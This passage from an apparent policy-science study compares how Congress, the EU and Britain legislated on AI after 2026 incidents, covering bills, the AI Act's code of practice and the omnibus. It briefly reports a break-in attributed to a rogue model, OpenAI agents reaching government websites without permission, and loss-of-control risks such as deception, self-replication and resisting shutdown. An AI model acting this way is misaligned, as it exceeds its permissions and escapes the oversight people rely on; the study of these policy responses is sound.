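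Bills followed within days of the break-in. On 23 July the *Washington Examiner* reported that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had unveiled their shutdown bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) calls the intruder a rogue model. The bill would require developers to report covered incidents within 15 days and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response in proportion to the danger. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day.

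A third House bill from the same days, H.R. 9914, would let companies share information about AI security risks and agree to delay a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law. In September, after several companies backed a slower pace of development, four chatbot subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of unlawful coordination, as Lau and colleagues report.

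The break-in probably sped up existing proposals more than it prompted new ones. Most of the FRONTIER Act came from a draft that was seven weeks old, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed model testing in 2025, and Moran had introduced an incident-reporting bill earlier in the summer. The containment language Subramanyam wanted is better evidence of a direct effect, because he asked for it in response to the break-in.

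The event also changed which danger the public focused on. Lau and colleagues describe a shift from AI's consequences for cybersecurity in August to the loss of human control in September. That month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached American and Australian government websites without permission, and on 25 September it paused training of its most capable models.

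Legislators responded by combining images of AI, using an economic argument to win a safety vote. On 16 September ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to House leaders that the incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security". In the letter, included in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they cited threats to the financial system and infrastructure and called the incidents warning shots.

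No law resulted. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and one objection is usually enough to do that. Birkland's comparison suggests this outcome, because a bill was ready but still widely disputed.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that filled part of the gap. It commits the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord overlaps with the FRONTIER Act but lacks its daily fines and the power to suspend a model. If the accord works, it could weaken the case for an AI law, as guidelines from the National Institutes of Health did for a law on genetic engineering in the 1970s.

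A coalition had already rejected voluntary measures as a substitute for binding rules. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), it asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and a federal floor that states could build on. The signers include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Groups concerned with children and consumers were therefore asking for the same rules as groups concerned with extinction, so lobbyists had bundled these risks although the law had not yet done so.

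### Did the data-center bill replace a safety bill?

The data center vote, held on the same day as both letters, is the best federal candidate for vehicle substitution. Gold reports that when reporters asked House Republicans how they planned to address AI safety, some pointed to the electricity bill. Members of both parties wanted an achievement to campaign on, and the bill gave them one that could be described as AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) notes that both lead sponsors and many Republican cosponsors were in competitive races.

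Congress can't force state regulators to adopt a federal standard when they set electricity rates, so the bill only tells them to consider one. Analysts quoted by Howland thought it would largely reinforce a change that states were already making.

The evidence for substitution has two gaps. Nobody has shown that House leaders would have scheduled a safety bill if the electricity bill had not existed, and Speaker Mike Johnson's view that AI companies could regulate themselves suggests they would not have. Demand for safety legislation also kept rising after the vote. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. However, new warnings from the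 industry could have raised demand enough to hide any drop caused by the electricity bill.

If one image of AI did replace another, the replacement was household energy costs. That doesn't fit the labor half of the crowding-out claim and fits the industrial half only loosely. Portuondo and Davidson (2026), in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*, describe weeks of debate among House Republicans about how to answer the backlash against data centers. Party leaders wanted construction to continue, and a bill on who pays the energy costs allowed that.

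The data center moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed combines the labor, energy and safety images of AI in one bill. It would stop construction until Congress passes laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, give workers a share of AI's economic gains, and protect against higher energy bills. Steptoe lists the bill as introduced, so it has advanced no further than the layoff-reporting bill or the shutdown bill.

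### Other reasons the safety bills stalled

President Trump's opposition is the most obvious obstacle to federal AI legislation. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so his party's leaders in Congress had to consider the risk of a veto. Yet an AI accountability bill failed without that obstacle in the previous Congress, when President Biden had himself ordered frontier developers to report on safety. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar had gotten that bill through committee. By September 2026 they were working on a successor, and Thune was unsure whether it would make any progress.

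Lack of time is a weaker explanation. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short time left before the elections and to other priorities. But the House found time for the electricity bill, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. The schedule mostly reflected which subjects leaders preferred.

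Disagreement over preemption hurt the frontier bills more than other AI bills. It divided people who agreed about the danger. Several safety groups and Democrats opposed the Obernolte–Trahan approach because of its effect on state law, and Cantwell also objected to overriding the states with a weak federal standard. But a layoff-reporting bill that involves no such conflict also stalled, so preemption can't be the general reason AI bills fail.

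The influence of money on AI bills is hard to judge because it comes from several sides. Legis1 counted 1,351 lobbying filings on AI from 475 organizations in this Congress by February. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised more than $100 million to elect candidates who favor light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The campaign against Bores did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act, though company lobbying may have helped to narrow it.

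The states help to separate these causes. Trump cannot veto state bills, and preemption doesn't divide state legislators in the same way. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws, but their governors cut the strongest duties. Industrial arguments therefore seem able to weaken safety provisions even without the obstacles in Washington, while the absence of any federal law owes more to the president and the fight over state authority.

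### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures, that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and that groups favoring safety rules did well.

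Safety stayed on the agenda in the weeks after a campaign about jobs and bills. On 19 November Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs's office presents as broad safety legislation (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On the same day 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

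The caucus cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for its work, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). George Whitesides, a California Democrat and co-chair, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security as the dangers. The caucus also promises not to slow innovation or threaten America's lead, so the industrial image appears in both its program and its name. Whitesides wants it to refine bills and help bring them to the floor, where the summer's eleven committee-approved bills had stalled.

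The change of majority will make shifts in AI legislation in 2027 hard to explain. A rise in labor bills could come from public worry about jobs or simply from new Democratic committee chairs, and a rise in frontier bills would be similarly ambiguous.

Pending bills lapse on 3 January, but the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto power will remain. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted. The electricity bill received over a hundred more votes than that, but no frontier-model bill has yet had a vote in either chamber.

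## The European Union and Britain as comparisons

American AI bills face a president hostile to regulation, a 60-vote threshold in the Senate and a dispute over state law, so it is hard to tell how much policy images of AI affect the outcome. The European Union and Britain have none of these obstacles. The EU adopted binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, using powers meant for regulating trade. British leaders have warned about losing control of AI since 2023, but Britain has no law on that risk.

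### A law about products

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonize national laws so that goods and services can move freely among its member states. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Officials who wanted an EU law on AI therefore had to treat AI mainly as something people buy and sell.

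The European Commission, the EU's executive, modeled its April 2021 proposal on the rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks its product against technical standards, declares that it complies, and can then sell it in every member state. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and left most others alone. It contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, and so nothing on a model that resists correction. This is what jurisdiction capture would predict for an industrial venue.

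### How the frontier rules got in

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the Parliament's research service. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while both institutions were still working on the text. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models that other companies build products on.

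That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a national developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise of December 2023 gave all developers of general-purpose models some duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

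The act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the declaration that 28 countries and the EU had signed a few weeks earlier at a British summit. The EU put into law the loss-of-control image that Britain had helped to spread.

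Timing mattered as much as the policy image. The EU was still considering the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, much as Congress was already discussing an oil-spill bill when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. If the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it would have needed a new proposal to address the new worry.

### The code of practice

The act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals among the possible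 causes.

A developer that signs the code must set an acceptable level for each risk in advance and must not release a model that exceeds it. It usually has to bring in outside evaluators, which California's SB 53 does not require. If its model is involved in a serious cyberattack, it must report the incident within five days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risks, and called other parts, such as the rules on copyright, harmful to innovation.

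The product-safety model still limits the rules. They apply to models that a company places on the market, and the preamble generally exempts models used only for a company's own internal processes. The code has developers assess a model before release, but a laboratory that kept a model in-house to help build its successors might never owe those duties. The act also excludes military uses. The law therefore covers loss of control, but jurisdiction capture narrowed the range of models it reaches.

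### Workers in the same law

The AI Act also regulates AI at work. Its high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, allocate tasks, monitor performance, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers must tell workers before using such a system. The act also bans AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

In the same year, the EU adopted a separate directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, which requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker. Parliament's employment committee handled the directive, while its internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act. Labor protections and frontier rules became law within months of each other, which is evidence against vehicle substitution.

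### The competitiveness turn

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A month later Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's economic decline that counted EU technology rules among the causes. In February 2025 the Commission said it would drop a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

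The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments that offered the companies part of what they wanted. Parliament approved a revised version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

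| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring (due August 2026) | Begin once standards are ready, by December 2027 at the latest | Begin on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (due August 2027) | Begin once standards are ready, by August 2028 at the latest | Begin on 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it; companies have no duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
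| Public register of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish the duty to register | Keep it, with less to fill in |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to the law on machinery |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | No new rule | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on models with systemic risk | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The competitiveness drive mostly delayed protections for workers. A job applicant whom an AI system rejects in early 2027 will not have the act's high-risk safeguards, though the developer of the model behind that system already has duties covering weapons and loss-of-control risks. The crowding-out claim is that the labor and industrial images together push out catastrophic risk. However, the Digital Omnibus, which drew on the industrial image, delayed labor rules but did not delay the rules on catastrophic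 risk.

The new bans show again that lawmakers use an open bill to address whatever danger is prominent at the time. The Commission's proposal was meant to lighten the burden on business and did not include the bans, which lawmakers added later.

Late standards and slow national governments explain part of the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk AI came out only in October 2026, according to the research service's timeline. By March 2026, only eight national governments had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But missing standards don't explain the weaker duty on staff knowledge. They don't explain the frontier exception either, since the Commission hasn't yet asked for standards for general-purpose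 models and companies already had a code they could follow for the duties on those models.

The frontier duties also fall on a few companies, most of them American, so they cost European industry little. The governments that fought hardest against such duties in 2023 had domestic developers to protect, which fits this explanation. Warnings about rogue AI in the summer of 2026 can't have saved the duties, because the Commission had already left them alone in November 2025.

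Industry complained that the wider deregulation drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups complained that it went too far (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought time. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) does not include the employment committee among those that gave opinions. Parliament therefore postponed the rules on AI in hiring without formal advice from the members who handle labor law, which is a small sign of jurisdiction capture on the labor side.

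### Powers without many people

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The omnibus added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, including the right to enter and seal business premises. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise both the tool and the model.

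The powers took effect days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office did not need a new law to do this, and American regulators likewise used existing powers to respond to Three Mile Island.

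The office's capacity is small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Touzet, an expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, suggested starting with areas such as cyber risk but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". She is worried that some risks could displace others even after a law has passed, when a small staff has to choose which to examine first.

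The European Commission also addressed misuse separately. On 7 July, the day before the EU's institutions signed the omnibus, it published *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes AI as a way to find weaknesses in software and automate attacks.

### Britain after Bletchley

The British government first adopted the industrial image of AI. In a March 2023 paper, it promised a "pro-innovation" approach in which existing regulators would apply shared principles, with no new law. After warnings that spring that AI could cause human extinction, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took up the issue of extreme risks, and in November 2023 he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or not.

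Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models. Sunak argued that the government should not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's program, mentioned such legislation but did not list a bill. Ministers first planned a short bill within months. By early 2025 they had put it off until at least the summer, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. In June they postponed it by at least another year so that it could also cover copyright.

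In February 2025 ministers renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited the misuse image better than the loss-of-control image. The institute's work changed less. It continued to study whether models can evade oversight, and in July it began a program to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

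Pressure for a law continued. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a call from the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated international principles should come first.

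Burnham set out his position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, asked how the government would deal with companies using AI to improve AI without people involved. Burnham answered by reading from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which said that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The letter also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

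Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee gives AI a new venue at the top of the British government, but it cannot impose duties on companies.

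### Why Britain has no statute

Friction explains much less in Britain than in the United States. A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons' schedule, and no president can veto its bills. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by only about a year. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, and the King's Speech that summer included about 40 bills. The AI bill stalled because ministers chose not to introduce it.

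One reason may be that the loss-of-control image came with remedies that needed no law. A minister asked about rogue AI could point to the summit, the institute and the testing agreements. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health reduced the demand for an American law on genetic engineering in the same way. Labour saw that these measures were not enough and promised to make the rules binding, so this reason explains Sunak's decisions better than those of his successors.

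Economic hopes probably mattered more after 2024. In January 2025 the government adopted a plan to expand computing capacity and spread the use of AI, and that September it signed a technology agreement with the United States alongside large investments from American companies. A law on frontier AI would have bound some of those companies. Ministers could also argue that a British law may do little about a dangerous model trained and run in another country. That argument supports Burnham's preference for an international agreement. The EU faced the same problem and legislated anyway, but it had the advantage of a much larger market that developers are reluctant to leave.

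The copyright dispute is the closest British example of fears about work delaying a bill on frontier AI. In the spring of 2025, the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which creative works they had used. Musicians and writers supported the amendments because they feared for their livelihoods. The government defeated the amendments, and ministers then widened their planned AI bill to cover copyright. Adding copyright slowed the frontier rules, as bundling did with the draft Great American AI Act. But ministers had already postponed the bill before widening it, so copyright can't be the main cause of the delay.

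### Comparison with the American record

| | Prominent images | Binding frontier rules | Rules on AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Industrial, with rights and safety | Yes, since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, in the same act, mostly delayed to December 2027 |
| Britain | Loss of control, misuse and industrial | None | No AI statute |
| US Congress | Industrial, with loss of control rising in 2026 | None | None |
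| California | Catastrophic risk, industrial and labor | Yes, since 2025, weaker than the first bill | Yes, since 2026 |

An industrial venue can legislate on catastrophic risk, as one did in the EU, and a government can take loss of control seriously without writing a law, as Britain's has. The industrial image affected the outcome in both places, as it did in California and New York. It narrowed the EU's frontier rules before they passed, and it probably helped to delay Britain's. Labor concerns don't seem to have blocked either set of rules.

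Two cases can't show how often any of this happens. The EU and Britain differ in market size, legal powers and the number of developers they host, and any of these could explain why only one has a frontier law. The cases also aren't independent. Words from the Bletchley declaration ended up in the AI Act, and both British parties delayed legislation partly in response to American or European decisions.

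Counting statutes may also be a poor way to judge how seriously each government treats the risk. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and no legal right to see a model, while the EU's evaluation unit has that right and about a third as many people. It isn't obvious which arrangement would detect a dangerous model first.

The EU could be a better test if a European company became a leading frontier developer. The Union would then have a domestic industry to protect from its own frontier rules, as France and Germany thought they had in 2023. If it still kept the duties on loss of control, it would seem less likely that these duties survived the omnibus because they fell mostly on foreign companies.
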